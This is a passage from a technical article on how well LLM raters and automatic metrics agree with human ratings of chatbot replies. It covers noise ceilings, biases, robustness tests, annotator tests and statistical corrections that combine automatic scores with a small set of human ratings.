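People also rated a full-precision version of the same chatbot, which gave better answers. Their average correctness rating rose from 1.24 to 1.43, but GPT-5.4's rose only slightly, to about 1.48, so it missed most of the improvement that people saw. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less on the worse version, which the team had deployed (kappa for correctness was 0.14, compared with 0.46 for the full-precision version).

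Comparing replies in pairs or taking the expected value of the score can break ties, but neither helps if the rater can't detect the difference in quality. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score corrects constant leniency, but the error often varies. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the models scored the weakest fifth of one set of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low.

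### Questions the rater can't answer

A rater that doesn't know the answer to a question has to rely on other clues, such as how detailed or convincing a reply sounds. Tests of general preference barely reveal this weakness. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a kappa with human verdicts of 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for the much newer GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the kappas were 0.31 and 0.61. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because it sometimes got these questions wrong itself. Across all 21 raters, the kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best current models have largely overcome the problem on these questions, but it will return on any question too hard for them.

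Adding more raters helps little if they all lack the same knowledge. Rao and Callison-Burch collected cases in which Jev, a cheaper specialised model, was confident but disagreed with the reference label. In 82 of 83 such cases, the median verdict of three stronger LLM raters matched Jev's. Some of this agreement could instead be due to mistakes in the reference labels.

The most direct remedy is to give the rater the knowledge it lacks. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), the rater received an expert's answer and scored how many of its main teaching points a reply covered. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with experts' scores and a weighted kappa of 0.66. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote the criteria for judging replies to professional questions. As raters, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.60 with two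 experts, about the same as the experts' kappa with each other (0.59).

Both studies report agreement only for when the LLM raters had the experts' material, so neither shows how much that material improved the ratings. The method also needs an expert for every question and, like any checklist, covers only what that expert thought of.

### Languages with less training data

Language models' ratings are less dependable in languages where they have seen less training text. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five models gave consistent verdicts across 25 languages on five tasks. The average Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in languages with little training data. Neither larger models nor training on multilingual data directly solved the problem.

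An LLM rater can be consistent and still disagree with people. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa between an LLM rater and people was 0.49 for choosing between two replies and 0.31 for scoring single replies. Agreement on single replies was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. Even so, the LLM rater's rankings of whole models had a Kendall correlation of 0.76 with people's rankings, so the average results hid much of the disagreement about single replies.

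Fu and Liu found that combining several models made the ratings more consistent. But the combined ratings can be consistently wrong, so developers still need human ratings in each language they plan to use. The survey lists several studies that used LLM raters in other languages without checking them against human judgements.

### Robustness and correlation

Replies can be shaped to raise a metric's score without being any better, and a metric is robust if it resists this. Robustness is separate from correlation with human ratings, because a correlation depends only on the replies in the test set. Suppose a metric ranks 500 ordinary replies exactly as people do, but gives top marks to any reply with some odd feature that none of the 500 has. Its Spearman correlation on the test set is 1, yet it would give top marks to even a bad reply with that feature. Conversely, a metric could reliably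 reject damaged replies but be unable to tell a good reply from an average one.

In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) measured both agreement with human ratings and robustness to altered replies on the same conversations, 100 from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat. For each conversation, they altered or replaced a good human reply in about 20 ways, grouped into four categories, and checked whether the original scored higher. They tested the trained metric UniEval and language models, scoring the latter by both the number the model wrote and the expected value. The table shows Kendall correlations with overall human ratings and the average failure rate across the categories.

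| Metric | DailyDialog: correlation | DailyDialog: failures | Topical-Chat: correlation | Topical-Chat: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written number | 0.56 | 10% | 0.62 | 1% |
| GPT-4o, expected value | 0.53 | 3% | 0.59 | 1% |
| GPT-3.5, written number | 0.51 | 17% | 0.47 | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, expected value | 0.49 | 12% | 0.47 | 3% |
| UniEval | 0.35 | 23% | 0.49 | 1% |

On Topical-Chat, the two GPT-3.5 scores correlated equally well with human ratings, but one failed almost five times as often as the other. On DailyDialog, GPT-4o's written number correlated slightly better than its expected value but failed more than three times as often. Vasselli and colleagues attribute much of this to ties between the written numbers. So some of the failures probably occurred because the rater detected no difference between the replies, not because it rated the altered one higher.

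Robustness also varied by dataset. UniEval failed on 1% of the altered replies in Topical-Chat but on 23% in DailyDialog, where one category accounted for most of the failures. Its developers had trained it on data based on Topical-Chat conversations. Topical-Chat replies are also about three times as long as those in DailyDialog, which may make bad ones easier to spot.

Correlation with human judgements may be enough for a developer comparing chatbots that nobody has tuned to the metric. Robustness matters much more when the metric is used to choose which reply a user sees or to supply the reward in training. ADEM's failures and the 2023 perturbation test had already suggested that correlation doesn't guarantee robustness, but Vasselli and colleagues note that researchers still don't routinely test new metrics for it.

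## What an agreement figure does and does not show

A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on the raters, the replies and the method of calculation, so a correlation of 0.55 may be close to the best possible on one dataset and mediocre on another.

### The noise ceiling

The same person may give the same reply a 3 one day and a 4 the next, and no metric can predict which. Even a perfect metric would therefore have a correlation below 1 with human ratings. Researchers call the highest possible correlation the noise ceiling.

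The ceiling depends on the reliability of the ratings, *R*. This is the correlation we would expect between the average ratings of two separate groups of people, equal in size, who rate the same replies. Suppose each average rating *h* is the reply's true value *t* plus a random error unrelated to *t*. *R* is then the share of the variance in *h* that comes from *t*. A perfect metric outputs *t*, so its correlation with the ratings is the standard deviation of *t* divided by that of *h*:

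$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_h} = \sqrt{R}$$

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines the ceiling in the same way and checks the estimate by squaring it, which should give the correlation between two rounds of ratings.

Charles Spearman's attenuation formula of 1904 covers imperfect metrics too:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{metric}} \cdot R_{\text{human}}}$$

$R_{\text{metric}}$ is 1 for a metric that always gives the same reply the same score. If the averaged human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect metric can reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.55 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.55/√0.5, or about 0.78.

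More raters raise the ceiling, but with diminishing returns. If one person's ratings have reliability $R_1$, the average of *k* people's ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

With $R_1$ = 0.25, three raters give a reliability of 0.50, but reaching 0.90 takes 27. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on semantics rather than chat, estimates that its ratings would need about 14 people per item to reach 0.90 for items out of context, and 25 to 29 for items in context.

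The correction can show whether noise is enough to explain a low correlation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 online workers rate 300 chatbot replies, with about three ratings per reply. They rated how strongly each reply showed five behaviours, such as guardedness (being cautious or refusing) and deference, rather than how good it was. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same replies.

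The panel's correlation with people was 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. The reliability of the human ratings was 0.43 and 0.20, which limits the correlations to about 0.66 and 0.45. Dividing each correlation by its limit gives roughly 0.9 for guardedness and 0.3 for deference. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains most of the shortfall for guardedness, but the panel was poor at recognising deference as people understood it.

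A corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the reliability used to correct it is an estimate, often based on few ratings. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are random. If the raters all prefer long replies, that preference counts as part of the "true value", and a metric that also scores long replies higher will show more agreement.

### One rater or the average of many

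An LLM rater can agree with people's average rating much more closely than the people agree with one another. This doesn't necessarily make it a better rater than a person, because an average is easier to match. Each person's quirks lower their correlation with any other person, but the quirks largely cancel out in an average.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practising managers rated ten AI-written answers to business problems on four quality dimensions, each from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers, and its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. The average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The paper concludes that Claude agrees with the managers' collective opinion more consistently than one manager agrees with another.

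For a fair comparison, each manager should also face an average. If every pair of raters has a correlation of ρ, one rater's expected correlation with the average of *m* others is

$$\rho \sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

With ρ = 0.158 and *m* = 15, the formula gives about 0.34. Claude's 0.715 is about twice that figure, compared with about four and a half times 0.158. The formula is only approximate for Spearman correlations, and ten answers are too few to be sure of the size of Claude's lead.

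*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports two useful benchmarks for its own ratings: the correlation between a typical rater and the average of the others, and the noise ceiling for a perfect predictor. A metric that correlates better than the typical rater does may still be well below the ceiling. In a small sample, a metric can exceed the ceiling by chance.

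### Good at ranking chatbots, bad at ranking replies

Averaging over many replies also removes noise from the metric's scores, so a metric that is almost useless on single replies can rank chatbots very well. Suppose that chatbots differ in average quality by a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the metric's averages reflect these differences perfectly. Within each chatbot, scores and human ratings both vary with a standard deviation of 1, but independently of each other. The metric then can't tell a chatbot's good replies from its bad ones. If we average *n* replies per chatbot, the expected correlation is

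$$r_n = \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 1^2/n}$$

| Replies averaged per chatbot | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 (turn-level) | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.96 |

The same thing happens with human ratings. After removing workers who didn't rate a deliberately broken chatbot clearly below the others, Ji and colleagues found that correlations between two workers' ratings were most often between 0.6 and 0.7. The much higher correlation between their two rounds (0.969), mentioned earlier, came from averages of roughly 100 conversations per chatbot.

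The agreement between people and LLM raters in Contreras's study rose in the same way. Across the five behaviours, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single replies and from 0.38 to 0.78 for the 25 models' average scores. Each model had only about 12 replies, so much of the noise remained in the averages. A developer who saw only the 0.78 for guardedness might overestimate how well the panel agrees with people on a single reply.

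Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of a chatbot's replies. If a metric scores long replies too highly and one chatbot always writes at length, that chatbot's average will be too high however many replies the developer scores. This is one way a metric can agree with human judgements better on single replies than on chatbots' average scores, as METEOR did on the DSTC6 Twitter data (0.32 against 0.08).

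### Who does the rating

A metric can agree fairly well with one group of people and hardly at all with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows this with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five online crowdworkers had rated every summary on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from an LLM rater, Qwen2.5 32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

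The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, which suggests that careless answers do not explain the low correlations. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The noise ceiling was about 0.91 for the crowdworkers and between 0.85 and 0.98 for the experts, so correcting for noise would barely change the low correlations.

A weak LLM rater doesn't explain the gap either. As the rater's size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the LLM rater did.

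The experts and crowdworkers apparently responded to different things. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The article being summarized accounted for more of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, 11% to 16%. Their ratings were therefore of little use for comparing systems, however consistent they were.

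Narayanan doesn't establish why the experts and crowdworkers differed, or which group was right. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second round, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, so the procedure may matter as much as the expertise.

These are summaries, and the gap may be smaller in conversation. Ji and colleagues describe Amazon's first Alexa chatbot competition, in which volunteer employees acted as experts. Their overall scores correlated at 0.93 with those of ordinary users, although their ratings were 20% lower on average. In Ghazarian and colleagues' Alexa data, however, averaged reply marks agreed much better with annotators' ratings of a conversation than with users' ratings. A developer who wants to know what users think should, if possible, validate the metric on users' ratings.

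### When nearly every reply is good

Correlation measures how well a metric separates replies that differ in quality, so it falls when the replies become more alike. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the quality of the replies has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89. If a better chatbot writes replies whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though the metric's errors are no larger.

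*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for chatbots that give emotional support over many months. GPT-4o rated dialogues from two versions of the same Mistral model, one that read the user's full history and one that retrieved only the most relevant sessions. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on a sample of 30 dialogues.

| | Full history | Retrieved sessions |
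|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's average ratings (out of 5) | 4.32–4.42 | 4.90 |
| Identical ratings from GPT-4o and people | 70% | 86.7% |
| Average difference in rating | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.61 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o's ratings were closer to people's for the better version, yet kappa and the correlation both fell by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to nearly all the human ratings being at the top of the scale. The low kappa doesn't mean that GPT-4o became a worse rater, but GPT-4o could have matched a high percentage of the human ratings without being able to recognise the few weaker dialogues. These ratings were for whole dialogues, but the same would happen with single replies.

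A wide range of scores has the opposite effect. Contreras chose the 300 replies partly by the LLM raters' scores, so that low, middling and high scores were all well represented. This helps when studying rare behaviours but, as Contreras points out, it probably makes agreement look better than it would on a random sample.

Narrow ranges also produce ties. Suppose people give 26 of 30 replies a 5 and the other four a 4. They have then rated one reply above the other in only 104 of the 435 possible pairs. A metric that gives every reply a different score and orders all 104 pairs correctly has a Kendall correlation of 104/435, or 0.24. The version that allows for ties, τ-b, gives 0.49. A metric that scored the replies only as 4 or 5, exactly as people did, would get a τ-b of 1. A coarse metric can therefore get a higher coefficient than a finer one that makes no ordering mistakes. These ratings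 can't show whether the finer metric's extra distinctions are right.

### Mixing different questions

Most studies calculate one correlation over replies to many different contexts. The result then reflects both how well the metric identifies contexts that tend to get good replies and how well it ranks replies to the same context. The made-up scores below show these two abilities separately.

| Context | Reply | Human rating | Metric score |
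|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | A | 5 | 4 |
| Easy question | B | 4 | 5 |
| Hard question | C | 2 | 1 |
| Hard question | D | 1 | 2 |

For both questions, the metric gives the worse reply the higher score, yet its Pearson correlation over all four replies is 0.80 because it scores both replies to the easy question higher. In the earlier example with reward models, the correlation was negative despite the right choice every time. A developer who uses a metric to choose between replies should therefore calculate the correlation within each context and average the results, or count how often the metric gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred.

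Combining quality dimensions causes a similar problem. In the managers' study, Claude's correlation of 0.715 covered all four dimensions together. The separate correlations were 0.92 for the quality of the justification, 0.90 for keeping to the constraints, 0.70 for whether the rater agreed with the advice, and 0.53 for how easy it was to act on. Claude's average score was lowest for keeping to the constraints (3.20), the dimension the managers scored highest (4.66). Differences like this probably lowered the combined figure. Each separate correlation comes from only ten answers, so none is precise.

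### Replies that people disagree about

An overall figure can also hide poor agreement on the replies that are hardest to judge. Suppose an LLM rater labels 100 replies as good or bad. It matches the human label on 95% of the 80 replies that people all judge the same way. On the other 20, where people disagree, it matches the majority half the time, which is no better than guessing. Its overall agreement is still 86%.

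*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such divided items are in three sets of ratings from software engineering. One set covers 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers write to explain a change to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change and how well it gave the reason. On 45% to 50% of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24 to 0.40 for these messages, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for messages whose ratings differed by one point.

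LLM raters can appear to beat people on these divided items. He and colleagues give two reasons to distrust this result. First, the usual comparison sets the LLM rater against the median rating but the people against one another, which favours the LLM rater, as it did Claude in the managers' study. Second, researchers select items on which the people's ratings happened to differ, which guarantees low agreement among those people. The LLM rater's scores played no part in the selection, so the selection doesn't lower its agreement in the same way.

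To test for this selection effect, He and colleagues treated one person as the LLM rater. They left out that person's ratings, used the remaining people's ratings to identify the divided items, and compared the left-out person with the rest. On summaries of computer code, this person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo. Across all the items in each of the three sets, the best LLM raters from the original studies agreed with the pooled ratings less than a left-out person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

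Some replies may have no single right rating. One person might give the reply "No, pick one of them" to the question about painkillers a 5 for being correct and clear, and another might give it a 3 for not explaining the danger. Both ratings are reasonable, but their average is 4, which neither person chose. Measured against that average, an LLM rater that gives a 4 agrees perfectly and one that gives a 3 is a point off, even though only the 3 matches a person's rating.

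One solution is to treat the LLM rater as an extra member of the group and compare its ratings with each person's separately. He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree, where 0 is the agreement expected from random ratings and 1 is the agreement among people. Another solution is to let people select a set of answers instead of making them choose one. Narayanan mentions 2025 work by Guerdan and colleagues that contrasts the two methods. With a set, a person who considers both 3 and 5 reasonable can say so, and the researcher can tell this apart from carelessness.

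### Consistent but wrong

A rater can give a reply the same score every time and still agree poorly with human judgements. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 replies three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen did so for 92.3%, but their Pearson correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340.

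Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the nine annotators agreed almost perfectly and the noise ceiling was above 0.99. A narrow range of quality probably doesn't explain them either, since the annotators would then have struggled to agree so closely on the differences. However, the replies came from a very small version of GPT-2, so the correlations may be different for modern chatbots.

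Inconsistency limits how well a rater can agree with people, as $R_{\text{metric}}$ in the attenuation formula shows, but a consistent rater can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers sometimes report consistency because they can measure it without human ratings. A high consistency figure mostly shows that the model responds to the same prompt in the same way.

Agreement between two automatic measures can mislead in the same way. Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. On responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM raters' scores but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher without human ratings might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Reply length and formatting didn't explain the difference. The evidence is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04, uncorrected for the number of behaviours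 tested), but it is a reason not to validate one model's judgements only against another's.

### Scores that are all too high or too low

A high correlation doesn't mean the scores are right, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The metric's average rises by that amount too, so each score keeps its rank and its distance from the average.

In the managers' study, Claude's average score was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58. Despite the correlation of 0.715, Claude's score was within one point of the managers' average in only 57.5% of cases. A developer who used Claude to block every answer scoring below 4 would probably reject many answers that the managers liked.

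The two small models had the opposite bias. On the 100-point scale, Qwen's scores were 9.5 points too high on average and Llama's were 23 points too high. Llama's average error, ignoring direction, was 27.7 points, so much of its error came from scoring too high. A developer with some human ratings could estimate this offset and subtract it from every score, but that would leave Llama's correlation with human ratings at 0.275.

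## Combining automatic scores with a small set of human ratings

Published agreement figures come from other chatbots, other raters and other kinds of conversation, so developers should test a metric on their own data before using it. They can have several people rate a random sample of the replies that the metric will score, then check whether the metric's scores agree with those ratings about as closely as another person's would. They can also use the ratings to correct the metric's average scores.

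### Testing a rater against a held-out person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this check into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people and the LLM rater rate the same replies. Between 50 and 100 replies are usually enough.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each reply, they measure how close the LLM rater's score is to the remaining people's ratings, and how close the left-out person's rating is.
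3. They calculate the share of replies on which the LLM rater was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the LLM rater. Ties count towards both shares.
4. A paired *t*-test checks whether the LLM rater's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
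6. The LLM rater passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three people rate a reply 3, 4 and 5, and the LLM rater gives it a 4. If we leave out the person who gave it a 3, the remaining ratings are 4 and 5. The LLM rater's root-mean-square distance from them is 0.71 and the left-out person's is 1.58, so the LLM rater is closer.

Suppose that, over 100 replies, the LLM rater is closer on 32, the person is closer on 28, and they tie on 40. The shares are 0.72 and 0.68. With a margin of 0.2, the *p*-value is about 0.001, and with a margin of 0.1 it is about 0.04. If all three people had the same results, the correction would require a *p*-value below 0.027, so the LLM rater would pass with the larger margin and fail with the smaller one.

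The margin allows the LLM rater to be slightly worse than a person because it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In their tests, four models passed on almost every dataset with a margin above 0.3 and failed on almost every dataset with one below 0.05.

With the recommended margins and no examples in the prompt, none of six models passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed overall. But of the ten qualities that experts had rated, every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. Developers therefore need to run the test separately for each quality.

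The test requires the same people to rate every reply, which is often impractical with online workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each reply, replaces one with the LLM rater's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The LLM rater passes if the test can rule out an increase of more than 10% in disagreement (1 minus alpha). For example, if the human raters' alpha is 0.60, replacing one rating must not lower it by more than 0.04.

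Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when they reasoned before answering, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

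One set of images had independently established labels, so the researchers could check whether the test's results were correct. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as an average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing either test justifies using the LLM rater in place of one more person like those in the test, to rate the same quality in the same kind of reply. It doesn't show that the ratings are right, because people and the LLM rater may share a bias. Careless human ratings also make the test easier to pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a rater that answered at random sometimes passed when the human raters' alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

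Passing also doesn't guarantee that a rater can recognise bad replies. On SummEval, experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency. A small Mistral model passed on consistency, which Calderon and colleagues attribute to it giving 5s about as often as the experts did. A developer should therefore also check how the rater scores replies that people gave low scores.

### Correcting an average score

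A metric that fails these tests can still help to estimate a chatbot's average human rating. Suppose a developer has 10,000 replies but can pay for human ratings of only 200. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the average of the 200 human ratings is imprecise, while the average of the 10,000 automatic scores is biased. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines the two:

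$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - s_j)$$

The first term is the metric's average over all *N* replies. The second is the average gap between the human rating $h_j$ and the metric's score $s_j$ on the *n* replies that people rated. Suppose the metric averages 4.2 over 10,000 replies, and for the 200 rated replies, the human average is 3.7 and the metric's average is 4.1. The estimate is then 4.2 + (3.7 − 4.1) = 3.8. This is higher than the human average of 3.7 because the metric scored the 200 replies slightly lower than the full set, which suggests they were slightly worse than usual.

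If the metric is poor, this correction can be less precise than the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies all the metric's scores by a weight, λ. With λ = 1, the formula stays as above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the metric. When there are many more unrated replies than rated ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2 - 2\lambda r \sigma_h \sigma_s + \lambda^2 \sigma_s^2}{n}$$

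Here $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the human ratings and the metric's scores, and *r* is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_h/\sigma_s$, which gives

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2(1 - r^2)}{n}$$

The average of $n$ human ratings alone has variance $\sigma_h^2/n$. Adding the metric reduces this variance, and therefore the number of ratings needed for the same precision, by a fraction $r^2$. With a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the reduction is 36%, so 128 ratings with the metric are as precise as 200 without it.

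| Correlation | Ratings saved |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

The number of human ratings saved depends on how well the metric correlates with human judgements across single replies from the chatbot being evaluated. A metric that ranks chatbots very well but doesn't separate one chatbot's good replies from its bad ones saves almost no ratings.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tried an early version of this method on summaries and answers to questions. It cut the cost of human ratings by only 7% to 13%, partly because the metrics were weak. ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgements of one system's answers was 0.31.

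Noise in the human ratings limits the saving, just as it limits correlation. When workers rated the overall quality of summaries, the noise varied as much as the true quality did, so even a perfect metric could have saved only half the ratings. Chaganty and colleagues reduced the noise by having workers correct each summary and measuring how much they changed it, but this cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15.

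LLM raters have reduced the number of human ratings needed by a larger but still modest amount. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used about 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate the relative strength of 20 models. Adding GPT-4o mini's ratings made a set of human votes as informative as a set 20% to 25% larger. Across all the raters tested, the gain was 20% to 35%. With a 25% gain, a developer would need 160 human votes instead of 200.

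### Correcting a pass rate

For pass-or-fail judgements, developers can instead correct for the two kinds of error a rater makes. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true share of good replies is θ, the rater's pass rate *p* consists of the good replies it correctly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

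$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

If an LLM rater passes 80% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the true share of good replies is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 727 would be good. The rater would pass about 691 of those and 109 of the 273 bad ones, which adds up to 800, or 80%.

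The correction removes the bias but magnifies random error, because it divides by a number smaller than 1. If the rater is little better than guessing, $q_1 + q_0$ is close to 1 and the result is almost meaningless. Even in this example, if the developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from 200 randomly chosen replies, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. Using only the human ratings of those 200 replies would give a margin of about six points, and prediction-powered inference (with passes counted as 1 and fails as 0) would give about five.

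In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem on real data. They used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate how often each of six chatbots won comparisons in Chatbot Arena. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven LLM raters they examined on this data, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the same number of human votes. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

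*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction on a much larger scale. GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The specificity was estimated from three errors in 94 dissimilar pairs, and when few pairs are truly similar, a small error in this estimate can change the corrected rate a lot. For example, if GPT-5.4 had called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2% with a specificity of 0.968 but zero with a specificity of 0.95.

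The correction is least useful when a rater misses most failures. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on chatbots that handle customers' transactions, describes an LLM rater that caught only about 20% of the known types of failure. If such a rater flagged 2% of replies and never raised a false alarm, the true failure rate would be about 10%. But if it flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, even though the rater may be unable to recognise the failures in that batch. *Catching One in Five* concludes that, in that case, only human data can put a limit on the true rate.

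### Reusing the ratings for another chatbot

The advantage of correcting by sensitivity and specificity is that it still works if the share of good replies changes. Suppose people rated 50% of an old chatbot's replies as good, and the rater from the previous example passed 67.5% of them. The new chatbot's replies are 80% good, and the rater passes 84% of them.

Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would subtract the old gap of 17.5 points and estimate 66.5%, which is far too low. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer, (0.84 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 80%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

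This works only if the rater's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the new chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot, the specificity might fall from 0.60 to 0.40. The rater would then pass 88% of the replies, and the old correction would give 87% instead of 80%. Similarly, if two chatbots both give 80% good replies but the rater's specificity is 0.60 for one and 0.40 for the other, correcting both with the old figures would wrongly put the second seven points ahead. The safest solution is to have people rate a fresh random sample from each chatbot, and again after any major change to the chatbot or the rater.

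### Sending uncertain cases to people

Correcting an average doesn't make the scores of single replies more accurate, but a developer can improve those by having people rate the replies where the LLM rater's confidence is low and keeping the LLM's scores for the rest. Dang and colleagues did this by sending a reply to a person if its combined confidence score, described earlier, fell below a threshold.

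With a threshold of 0.4 and up to five reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini sent fewer than 30% of the 300 replies for review, including over 90% of those it had labelled wrongly. Gemini 1.5 Pro sent about 45% and caught only about 60% of its errors. Reviewing 45% of the replies at random would have caught about 45% of the errors, so Gemini's confidence scores added fairly little. Dang and colleagues chose the threshold by hand and warn that the method may send too many replies for review on more open-ended tasks.

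An automatic rater can also be confident and wrong, and people never review those errors. Developers should therefore have people rate a random sample of the replies it doesn't send for review. Suppose the rater sends 300 of 1,000 replies for review, and people judge 60% of them good. They also rate a random 100 of the other 700 and judge 90% good. The chatbot's estimated overall rate of good replies is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90% = 81%. Pooling the 400 human ratings would give 67.5%, because difficult cases are overrepresented among them.

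Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. Boyeau and colleagues warn that its confidence intervals may not be valid if the rated cases aren't a random sample, although they derive versions that adjust for some differences. Newer methods let earlier results guide which cases people rate next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proposes one for ranking models, in which the votes so far can determine which two models people compare next.
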